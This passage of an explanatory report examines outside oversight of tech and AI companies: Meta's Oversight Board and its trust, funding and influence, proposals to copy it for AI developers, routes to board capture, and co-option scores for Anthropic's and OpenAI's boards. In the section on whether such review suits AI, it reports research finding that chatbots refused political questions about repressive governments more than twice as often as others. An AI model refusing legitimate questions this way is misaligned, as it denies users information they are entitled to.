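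Google has since relied mainly on internal review. Google DeepMind, formed by a merger in 2023, has safety councils made up of its own staff. They know far more about its models than an outside panel could learn in four meetings, but they work for the executives whose plans they review.

### OpenAI's advisers

OpenAI convened a temporary commission in 2025 to advise on its nonprofit's charitable work, and in October of that year it created an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. The company chose the council's eight members, who specialize in subjects such as mental health and child development. They advise on how ChatGPT should treat distressed or young users, and OpenAI said it remains responsible for its own decisions.

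Early in 2026 the council's members reportedly objected to a planned ChatGPT mode for erotic conversations. OpenAI delayed the feature and then reportedly shelved it. The council's influence is hard to judge because the company also had commercial and technical reasons to drop the plan. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can order the company to halt a release.

| Body | Who chose the members | What they could see | What they could decide | Who paid them | What happened |
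|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board | Google and DeepMind, without naming them | Not public | Reportedly, the use of any artificial general intelligence | Not public | One reported meeting, in 2015 |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | DeepMind | Staff, documents and systems | What to investigate and publish | Nobody, though DeepMind covered the costs of their work | Ended after Google's 2018 reorganisation |
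| Google's external council | Google | Nothing, as it never met | Nothing binding | Nobody | Cancelled after nine days in 2019 |
| OpenAI's well-being council | OpenAI | What OpenAI presents to it | Nothing binding | Not public | Still advising in early 2026 |

Every panel in the table depended on the company for its existence. Meta's Oversight Board was an attempt to loosen that dependence.

### Company, trust and members

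Facebook (now Meta) set up the Oversight Board Trust in October 2019. According to Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019), the trust would oversee the Board's funding and formally appoint and remove its members. It is a Delaware purpose trust, the legal form that Anthropic later used. This form lets a founder divide duties among trustees (Business Law Today, 2019). A trust company invests the money, and up to six individual trustees direct how to spend it. The trust owns a separate company that employs the Board's staff and signs contracts with its members, so neither the staff nor the members work for Meta.

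The bylaws that the Oversight Board (2025) published and the trust agreement divide the work as follows:

| | Meta | Trustees | Board members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing trustees | Appoints them and names their chair | No vote | No vote |
| Choosing members | No vote | Appoint or reject the Board's candidates | Propose candidates by majority vote |
| Removing members | No vote | Can remove a member, but only for breaking the code of conduct | Can request a removal by a two-thirds vote |
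| Pay | Gives money to the trust | Approve the budget with the Board's co-chairs; earn $200,000 a year, or $220,000 for the chair, adjusted for inflation | Earn the sum in their contracts |
| Rulings on posts | Must carry them out unless that could break the law | No part | Make them |
| Policy recommendations | Must answer within 60 days, but may refuse | No part | Make them |

Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms, up to nine years in all, and the trustees may not remove them over their rulings. Meta helped recruit the first members but now has no vote on new ones.

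The trustees are more exposed to dismissal. Their first term lasts two years and each later term lasts three. Under the trust agreement published by the Oversight Board, Meta can tell any trustee to resign, without giving a reason, during the last six months of a term. It can also do so at the start of each later term, for a period that a December 2025 amendment appears to have extended from six months to twelve. If so, Meta can dismiss a trustee at will during half of each later term, up from a third.

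Anthropic's trustees serve shorter terms, but their fellow trustees decide whether they stay. On this point, Anthropic's Trust is better protected from the company than the trust behind the Oversight Board.

Meta has appointed trustees with reputations of their own, who would lose little by leaving. The six listed in the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* in 2025 included Kate O'Regan, a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court, and Robert Post, a former dean of Yale Law School. The chair, Stephen Neal, also sat on the board of Nvidia, which sells Meta a great many AI chips. An outside selector might have questioned that tie, though it need not have affected his work as a trustee.

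### From a disputed post to a ruling

A user who has lost an appeal to Meta can take the case to the Board, and Meta can also refer cases. A committee of Board members chooses which cases to hear. A panel of five members, at least one from the region the post mainly affects, then considers each case. The panel drafts a ruling with reasons and any dissent, and the whole Board can send the case to a new panel by majority vote.

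Meta has a large say in what the panel sees when reviewing its decisions. The company must provide the post, the post's history and the reasons for its decision. It can refuse requests for more, such as figures on how many people saw the post, if it considers the information unnecessary or has legal, privacy or technical objections.

Once the Board publishes a ruling, Meta has seven days to restore or remove the post. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it decides whether it has the technical capacity to treat them the same way. The Board cannot review private messages or anything on WhatsApp.

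Meta can rewrite the part of the bylaws that lists its duties if it consults the Board and the trustees agree. If a change would take away an existing power of the Board, two-thirds of the Board's members must also agree. Anthropic's Trust has no such protection for its rights under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

In the trust agreement, Meta commits only that it and its platforms "intend to follow" the Board's rulings. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law review article, describes the Board as a made-up body that exists at its creator's whim and whose rulings technically bind no one. That is a fair legal description, but in practice Meta has strong reasons to comply, since restoring a single post is a very small concession and openly defying the Board would be embarrassing.

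### Money that Meta cannot take back but need not renew

Meta promised $130 million when it launched the Board in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. In 2024 it committed to fund the Board for three more years, at a rate of at least $35 million a year according to Reuters' *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*. A later Reuters report, carried in CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*, gave the rate as at least $30 million. The Board had received more than $280 million by April 2026, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. The first two commitments alone add up to $280 million, so that total may leave out some of the later money.

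The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot demand the money back after a ruling it dislikes. If the trustees decide the trust can no longer serve its purpose, the remaining money goes to groups that protect free expression. The trustees can ask Meta for more money at any time, though it can refuse for any reason.

In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told Board members it might stop funding them after 2028. Meta had already cut the Board's funding significantly for 2026 and signalled further cuts for the next two years. Staff expected layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases. Engadget reported that Meta had paid only half of a reduced contribution for 2028.

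On May 28, 2026, Meta's Oversight Board announced extra funding to keep it running through 2028. Reuters put the amount at $13 million, which would cover about five months at the rate promised in 2024. In the announcement, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, co-chair Paolo Carozza thanked Meta for its leadership and said the company would keep referring difficult cases. The announcement contains no promise about 2029.

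A trust with several years' money protects reviewers well from punishment for one decision, but as the money runs down, they again have a reason to care what the company thinks of them. An endowment large enough to fund the Board from its investment income would remove most of this pressure. If the Board costs $30 million a year and the endowment earns 4% after inflation, the endowment would need to be about $750 million. Meta could afford that, but a company that funded such an endowment would give up its main way of closing a body that had stopped being useful.

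The Board has looked for other sources of money. Some AI companies have privately signalled interest in working with it, according to Engadget, but that would require changes to the Board's governing documents, and Meta had not agreed to them. Under the trust agreement, the trustees need Meta's consent to amend the agreement, set up another company or move the money to a similar trust. Meta, which is also developing advanced AI, can therefore decide whether the Board works for its competitors.

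### How often Meta follows the Board

In a little over five years the Board published more than 200 rulings, roughly 40 a year, out of millions of requests. Meta has to follow the rulings but may reject the Board's recommendations, so the share of recommendations it adopts is more informative. The Board counts about 75% as adopted in whole or in part. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). If the same proportion applies to those, Meta adopted about 245 at least in part.

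Some of the changes are real improvements. Following the Board's guidance, Meta gave users more specific notices when it removed their posts after government complaints about local law. Notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over a year. Criticism from the Board also led Meta to adopt new labels for AI-generated content.

The 75% figure is a flawed measure of influence. It counts a clearer notice the same as a major change of policy, and partial adoption may mean very little. Reviewers can also raise their score by asking for things the company is already willing to do, while a board that asked for harder things might score lower and still achieve more.

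In January 2025 Meta ended fact-checking in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech. Meta did not consult its Oversight Board about these changes, which were among the most important to its content policy since the Board began work. Fortune (2025) quoted Michael McConnell, then a co-chair of the Board, as saying that the change to one standard "actually came as a surprise to us". The Board criticised Meta that April for acting "hastily", but it could not restore the old rules.

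The Board has kept criticising Meta since its funding became uncertain. On October 20, 2026, the co-chairs issued a statement criticising Meta's handling of the Instagram account of "No Kings", an American protest movement, and of elections in Brazil and elsewhere (Oversight Board (2026)). *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs (2026)) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches for the removals. Meta might soon end the Board's funding, so this public criticism is decent evidence that its members still think for themselves.

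### The Yoshino and Lemos proposal

Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) call on AI companies to adopt similar oversight in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, published in July. They propose three main features. The overseers should be independent of the company and come from many parts of the world. They should apply standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience, such as international human rights law or a charter it has committed to in advance. They should also publish their decisions and reasoning, along with the company's response.

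One proposal for securing overseers' independence calls for irrevocable funding and fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause. The overseers would control their own membership and have a duty to act within a defined remit. They would make some binding decisions and some recommendations, and the company would have to respond publicly to both.

Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos call Anthropic's Trust "genuinely innovative" but object to its secrecy, its one-year terms and the shareholders' power to overrule it. They propose a second body that would judge particular company decisions and publish its findings, while the Trust would continue to appoint directors.

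Yoshino and Lemos disclose that they are members of the Board, which has a clear interest in the idea. Its co-chairs had already argued for independent oversight across the industry in *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), and new clients would bring in money just as Meta was reducing its contribution. This interest does not make the argument wrong. Yoshino and Lemos know from experience what such a body needs, and they admit that theirs is "far from perfect".

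The Oversight Board does not fully meet the conditions Yoshino and Lemos set. Its grants are irrevocable, but its future funding is not secure, and Meta's appointees can reject the candidates the Board's members choose. An AI company that copied the Board exactly would get less independence than Yoshino and Lemos recommend.

### Would it work for AI?

A company can usually restore a wrongly deleted post months later, with some harm to its author, but it cannot recall a model whose weights it has published or undo a cyberattack that the model made possible. The Board can take 90 days to select a case and aims to decide it within another 90. Even its expedited reviews may take 30 days. Yoshino and Lemos criticise legislation for being slow, but a review body that worked at the Board's normal speed would often finish after a developer had released its next model.

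The Board also relies on precedent. It can hear only a tiny share of disputes, so each ruling has to guide Meta in thousands of similar ones. Precedent works for questions that come up constantly, such as whether a slur is acceptable when someone quotes it to criticise it. But a developer makes only a few decisions a year about releasing a new frontier model, and each involves different capabilities and safeguards. In a podcast that August, Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino (2026) discussed what a selective, precedent-setting institution can provide, among other questions raised by the Board's experience.

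Human rights law gives reviewers useful guidance on censorship and privacy. It gives much less on how much risk to accept that a model will help someone build a biological weapon, or how sure a developer must be that it can control a model. For those questions, the reviewers would probably have to apply the company's own safety policy, which the company can usually change. They could still publicise a breach, or object when the company weakened a rule just before it would have applied.

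Publishing findings is also harder for reviewers of AI models, because a full account of why a model's safeguards failed might help people defeat them. If the reviewers published only a summary, the public would have to trust them more than it has to trust the Oversight Board, which can describe the Facebook posts it rules on.

These objections mostly concern decisions about catastrophic risk. This form of oversight suits everyday questions better, such as whether a chatbot refuses legitimate political questions, when a company may close a user's account, or how it treats teenagers. These cases are numerous and fairly easy to publish, and mistakes can usually be corrected. In July 2026 the Board released research on political censorship in models from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. According to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says*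 (2026), the models refused requests about repressive governments more than twice as often as requests about more democratic ones. Outsiders can ask a public chatbot such questions without the developer's permission, so some useful review doesn't require access from the developer.

Just Security published a call for several layers of accountability, including oversight boards, academic laboratories, civil-society watchdogs and councils of users. Having several layers would reduce the damage if a company stopped paying for one reviewer. It would also let each group do the work it is suited to, since a panel of human rights lawyers, for example, is poorly suited to testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

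### What review without appointment power has achieved

Outside reviewers have corrected individual decisions, improved some company rules and published information that managers might have preferred to keep private. DeepMind Health's reviewers published such information in two years on a small budget. The Oversight Board has done all three for longer, at far greater cost. These results are worthwhile, and the reviewers achieved them without sitting on a company's board or voting on its directors.

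It is much harder to find a case where such a body stopped a company from doing something its leaders badly wanted. The possible exception is OpenAI's erotic mode, which the company also had other reasons to abandon. Google ended two of its panels when they became awkward or no longer fitted its plans. Meta kept its Oversight Board but changed the rules without consulting it.

At Meta, people outside management can do little with the Oversight Board's findings, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can keep directors who ignore those findings. Published findings could have more effect at Anthropic and OpenAI, because Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's foundation can replace directors. Directors would find it harder to dismiss a critical report if the people who can replace them had also read it.

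## How appointing bodies are captured, and how to measure it

Trustees who receive a critical report still have to be willing to act on it. A checking body is captured when it serves the interests of the people it should be checking. Bribery is the crudest cause, but it is probably unlikely among trustees as prominent as Anthropic's. It seems more likely that well-meaning people come to depend on a company, grow fond of its leaders or fear damaging it, and gradually stop asking awkward questions.

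### Six routes to capture

| Route | Trace it would leave | Safeguard | Cost of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence over who is chosen | Executives suggested most appointees, or had worked with them | Outsiders draw up the shortlist, and the company publishes who proposed each appointee | Slower searches by people who know the business less well |
| Dependence on the company for information | Trustees' papers all come from managers, and their decisions always match managers' advice | A budget, staff and evaluators of their own | Money, and more people who know the company's secrets |
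| Pay and prestige | Fees that are large compared with a trustee's other income, or several paid posts in one group | Published fees with a cap that the company cannot vary | A low cap favors candidates who are already rich |
| Shared social circles | Common employers, funders and friends, and no recorded dissent | Trustees from other fields, and a duty on one of them to argue the opposite case | Newcomers take longer to learn the technology |
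| Hopes of later work | Trustees join the company, its partners or its investors soon after leaving | A waiting period of a year or two | Some good candidates refuse to serve |
| Fear of harming the company | Trustees accept a warning but postpone action until after a launch or funding round | Steps milder than dismissal, and a successor ready in advance | Executives can plan around a known procedure |

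None of these traces proves capture, because trustees who agree with good managers look much like trustees who no longer dare to disagree. Suppose an independent trust would reject one in five of the candidates that executives favour, and a captured trust only one in fifty. If someone initially thought the two equally likely, four appointments without a rejection should raise their estimate of the chance of capture to about 69%. That would justify asking questions, but not concluding that the trust is captured. Outsiders also rarely hear about rejections.

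Capture through social circles is the hardest kind to prevent. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, described echo chambers in Silicon Valley whose leaders truly believe that their work benefits humanity, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. She thought that people inside them might not ask the right questions about how to measure that benefit. Banning share ownership doesn't address this. Recruiting from outside these circles helps, but usually means less expertise. Paul Christiano, the only technical safety specialist to have served on the Trust, previously worked at OpenAI with people who went on to found Anthropic.

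A waiting period would have delayed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move from the Trust to an executive job at Anthropic, but it would not stop other companies from rewarding a compliant trustee. *The Labor Market for Directors and Externalities in Corporate Governance* (Levit and Malenko, 2014) models directors who hope for invitations to other boards. These directors become even stricter where most boards are strict, because a reputation for strictness gets them hired, and more lenient where most boards are friendly to managers. There are few leading AI developers, and some share investors and suppliers, so a trustee's reputation would probably spread quickly among them.

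Fear of harming the company may affect conscientious trustees most. If they believe Anthropic is safer than its competitors, they have a respectable reason to avoid a quarrel that might weaken it, and OpenAI's 2023 crisis showed how much a dismissal can put at risk. Since the stock market listing, a public statement by the trustees could also move the share price. Trustees need options between silence and dismissal, such as a private letter that the board must answer by a set date.

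### How success weakens a board

Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, asked how boards can supervise a chief executive who helps to choose them. In their model, nobody knows at first how able the chief executive is, and events then unfold in four steps:

1. The company's results come in, and the directors revise their estimate of the chief executive's ability.
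2. If a likely successor now looks better, they dismiss the chief executive. Otherwise they negotiate, openly or tacitly, over pay and over who will fill vacancies on the board.
3. The new board decides how closely to watch. Watching takes effort, and less independent directors dislike it more.
4. The directors may dismiss the chief executive after all because of what they learn.

Chief executives want to keep their jobs, so they prefer directors who will watch them less. Whether chief executives get such directors depends on how much better they seem than their possible replacements.

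Suppose directors think their chief executive is worth $100 million a year more to the company than the best available successor. A strict new director would save the company $20 million a year by catching mistakes, but the chief executive threatens to leave rather than work under that person. The directors lose less by choosing someone milder. If two bad years reduce the chief executive's advantage to $10 million a year, the directors can insist on the strict candidate and accept a resignation.

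The model therefore predicts that boards become less independent while a chief executive succeeds and more independent when results are poor, even if nobody acts in bad faith. In a later survey, *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, Hermalin and Weisbach (2003) concluded that real boards do seem to change with the chief executive's bargaining power. They also reported that a board's composition had no relation to company performance, although it did affect decisions such as replacing the chief executive. In the model, however, a company may have a weak board because it has done well, so its good results do not show that weak boards are harmless.

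This conclusion is awkward for an AI developer because a chief executive who succeeds commercially could gain a lenient board and then face less scrutiny on safety.

The Trust changes who negotiates. If Dario Amodei threatened to leave Anthropic over a strict director, the trustees would lose no money, because they own no shares. They might still give way if they thought his departure would harm the mission. The nominating committee's right of consent over the fourth Trust seat also gives the founders' side a formal position in the negotiation described by the model.

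### Counting directors who joined after the chief executive

Co-option means filling a board with directors who owe their seats to the chief executive they supervise. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, measured it as the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. They reasoned that chief executives usually have some influence over new directors, even when they do not sit on the nominating committee.

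The sample covered American companies in the S&P 1500 share index from 1996 to 2010, with 18,196 annual observations of co-option. On average, 47% of a board had joined after the chief executive, although 69% of directors counted as independent by the usual tests. The co-opted share varied across boards with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, or about three seats on a board of ten.

| Outcome | If co-option rises by 32 points from the average | If the whole board is co-opted, compared with none of it |
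|---|---|---|
| Link between poor share returns and dismissal | Almost two-thirds weaker | Close to zero on a fully co-opted board |
| Chief executive's pay | 7% higher, or about $345,000 a year | About 22% higher |
| Link between the chief executive's wealth and the share price | 12% weaker, but not statistically significant | 38% weaker, but not statistically significant |
| Investment in physical assets | 3% higher | 10% higher |

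The conventional measure of independence explained little about dismissals. Independent directors who had joined under the chief executive seemed to supervise less strictly than those who were already on the board. The earlier directors had hired the chief executive, so they did not owe him or her their seats.

A powerful chief executive might cause both high co-option and high pay, so Coles and colleagues tested their results using the stock exchange reform that Guo and Masulis also studied. The reform aimed to make boards more independent by requiring some companies to add independent directors, but these directors joined under the sitting chief executive, so it also made boards more co-opted. The main results mostly held. Guo and Masulis's finding that the reform made boards more willing to dismiss a chief executive can be right as well, because Coles and colleagues tried to separate the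 effect of co-option from the reform's other effects.

Some of their results are weaker than others. They counted every chief executive who left before the age of 60 as dismissed, though some must have left willingly. The link with investment was also no longer statistically significant when they compared companies with others in the same industry instead of with their own past.

Later researchers have disagreed about whether co-option is bad for companies. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links it to more innovation, mainly where the co-opted directors are formally independent. Managers who do not expect to lose their jobs over one failure may try riskier projects. *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (Miah and Hasan, 2025) concludes that co-opted boards adopt more takeover defences and pay managers more, and that their companies have worse financial results. The review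 *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* describes evidence on both sides.

The disagreement is partly about how to interpret the same behaviour. A board that keeps its chief executive after a bad year may be patient or captured. The innovation result also should not much reassure anyone worried about AI safety, because a board that gives managers more freedom to take risks may be what the trustees should prevent.

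### Anthropic's score

Five of the seven directors on Anthropic's board in April 2026 had joined after Dario Amodei became chief executive: Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Co-option was therefore 71%, well above the average in the American sample. But the Trust elected four of the five, counting Liddell as loops does. If those four are independent of Amodei, only Razavi counts as co-opted, and the score falls to 14%. Even that may be too high, because investors elected her.

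| Who counts as co-opted | Score |
|---|---|
| Everyone who joined after Amodei took office | 5/7 (71%) |
| Razavi, Kreps and Hastings | 3/7 (43%) |
| Razavi only | 1/7 (14%) |

The middle row is a compromise based on who elected the directors. When Kreps and Hastings joined the board, Anthropic had chosen every sitting trustee. By the time Liddell and Narasimhan joined, other trustees had elected two of the Trust's three members.

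If Amodei in effect decided a share *p* of the Trust's four choices, the board's expected co-option is (1 + 4*p*) ÷ 7. This would match the American average if *p* were about 57%. The public does not know *p*. Amodei might have suggested all four directors, or met them only after the trustees had decided. Trustees who trusted his judgment could also give him a great deal of influence without transferring any formal power.

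Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing who first suggested each director, whether executives interviewed the finalists, and whether the trustees have ever appointed someone over an executive's objection. It could do this without naming the unsuccessful candidates.

The measure also works poorly for founder-led companies. It counts Daniela Amodei as not co-opted because she was there from the start, although she is the chief executive's sister. Coles and colleagues also calculate the share of directors who are independent and have served longer than the chief executive, which averages 34% in their sample. At Anthropic this share is zero, because no independent director served before Dario Amodei. Treating the four Trust-elected directors as equivalent raises it to 57%.

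Coles and colleagues also offer a version that weights each director by time on the board, on the theory that influence grows with experience. Assuming that the Amodeis had served since early 2021 and Razavi since mid-2023, this version would reduce Anthropic's 71% to about 36%, because the Trust's directors were so new.

OpenAI's score is at least 78%, since seven of its nine directors joined after Sam Altman first became chief executive. Those seven joined after the 2023 crisis had shown how hard he was to replace. Hermalin and Weisbach's model predicts that chief executives have the most influence over appointments when they are hard to replace.

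### Shares for directors but not for trustees

Other Trust-elected directors besides Narasimhan also have stakes in Anthropic. Financial Express reports that Hastings, the board's lead independent director, and Liddell each hold 9,410 restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later. At the share prices Anthropic expected before the listing, each holding was worth about $659,000 to $734,000.

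The prospectus also says that a donor-advised fund Hastings established was interested in buying up to $300 million of shares in the public offering. Liddell and his wife were interested in buying up to $3 million through a trust, which would give them at least four times as many shares as he already held. Neither expression of interest was a commitment to buy.

The larger proposed purchase would be made by Hastings's donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose donor has given the money away but can still recommend which charities receive it. Hastings could not spend the fund's profits on himself, and the prospectus does not count its proposed purchase as his. He might still care about those profits, since a 10% fall in a $300 million holding would cost the charities $30 million. To a billionaire, that loss could matter more than his own stock units.

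Razavi's entry shows a similar gap in ownership tables. She has no shares in her own name, but funds run by her firm, Spark Capital, own Anthropic stock. Anyone looking for conflicts of interest should therefore also ask about directors' employers, families and charitable funds.

There is a good case for letting directors own shares. Directors have to consider shareholders' interests anyway, and those who own shares lose money when the company wastes it. Shares also help attract people who could earn them elsewhere. A director whose savings would shrink after a serious accident has a personal reason to help prevent one.

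That last argument is limited because a share's price cannot fall below zero, while the harm to other people can far exceed the company's value. Suppose a risky release has a 95% chance of raising the share price by 10% and a 5% chance of causing an accident that halves it. A shareholder gains 7% on average, however many people the accident would hurt. Coles and colleagues also found no significant link between outside directors' shareholdings and how readily boards dismissed a chief executive for poor results, so giving directors shares may improve supervision less than supporters hope.

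Small holdings probably matter little to people as wealthy as Hastings. Large new purchases are harder to defend, because the directors already had shares and the extra ones add a conflict of interest without clearly improving how they supervise the company. The trustees could ask the directors they elect to buy no more shares, or to keep the ones they have for several years after leaving the board. Having to keep the shares would make a short-lived rise in the price less tempting, though it might put off some candidates.

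### What Pennsylvania could correct at the Hershey Trust

Anthropic's Trust is too young to show how trustees behave over decades. The trust that the chocolate maker Milton Hershey set up in the early 1900s to support a boarding school for poor children has a longer record. *Hershey Trust agrees to changes amid allegations of corruption* (DuVall, 2016) reports that by 2016 the trust owned 30% of the Hershey Company and controlled 81% of the votes. Those votes made it an appointing body. It also had an immense endowment, and Pennsylvania's attorney general supervised it.

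In 2002 the trustees tried to sell the company to diversify the school's investments, and the attorney general went to court to stop them. State law now requires trustees to prove in court that a sale would serve the charity's best interests, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Hershey Trust Pressured to Expedite Governance Changes*. In 2003 the attorney general's office reached a settlement with the charity to limit self-dealing (transactions in which trustees benefit themselves).

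Complaints about the Hershey Trust's board continued. In 2011 Robert Reese, a former board member, accused the board of financial irregularities. He later withdrew the charges, but the state kept investigating, without public hearings. It examined allegedly excessive pay and the purchase of a golf course with the Milton Hershey School's money, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Pa. Asks 3 Board Members to Resign From Hershey Trust* (2016).

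The investigation ended in a second settlement in 2013, with no penalties. The settlement set a basic fee of $30,000 a year for directors of the trust company, plus $4,500 for each daily session of more than four hours, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Settlement ends Hershey charity probe imposes rules on board* (2013) reported. It also limited how many paid posts directors could hold across the Hershey organisation. LeRoy Zimmerman, a former chairman of the charity, had held three paid board seats. He had also been the state's attorney general, whose office supervised the charity.

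Critics said that questionable spending continued after both settlements, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Critics Question Whether AG Office Demands Will Reform Hershey Trust* (2016). A stricter third agreement, in July 2016, limited trustees to ten years in office and $110,000 a year in pay, according to Fortune's *Hershey Trust Reform Deal Is Announced By Pennsylvania AG* (2016). Five of the longest-serving and highest-paid members, half of the board, had to leave by the end of 2017.

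Outside supervision thus removed trustees nobody else seemed able to remove, but only after 13 years and three agreements. Kathleen Kane, the attorney general supervising the trust at the time of the 2016 agreement, had lost her licence to practise law while she faced criminal charges over leaking grand jury information and lying about it. She was later convicted and resigned, according to Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School*. Two investigations had cleared the trustees before the state pressed half of them to leave.

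The 2013 and 2016 agreements dealt mainly with things that officials can count or document, such as fees, expenses, years of service and overlapping posts. An attorney general would find it much harder to show that trustees had chosen timid company directors out of friendship with the managers. OpenAI's foundation already has state supervisors who could use Hershey's remedies if its directors overpaid themselves or stayed too long. Anthropic's Trust has no known equivalent supervisor. Its trustees have tended to leave early, so publishing their fees and restricting their later jobs would probably do more good than a ten-year limit.
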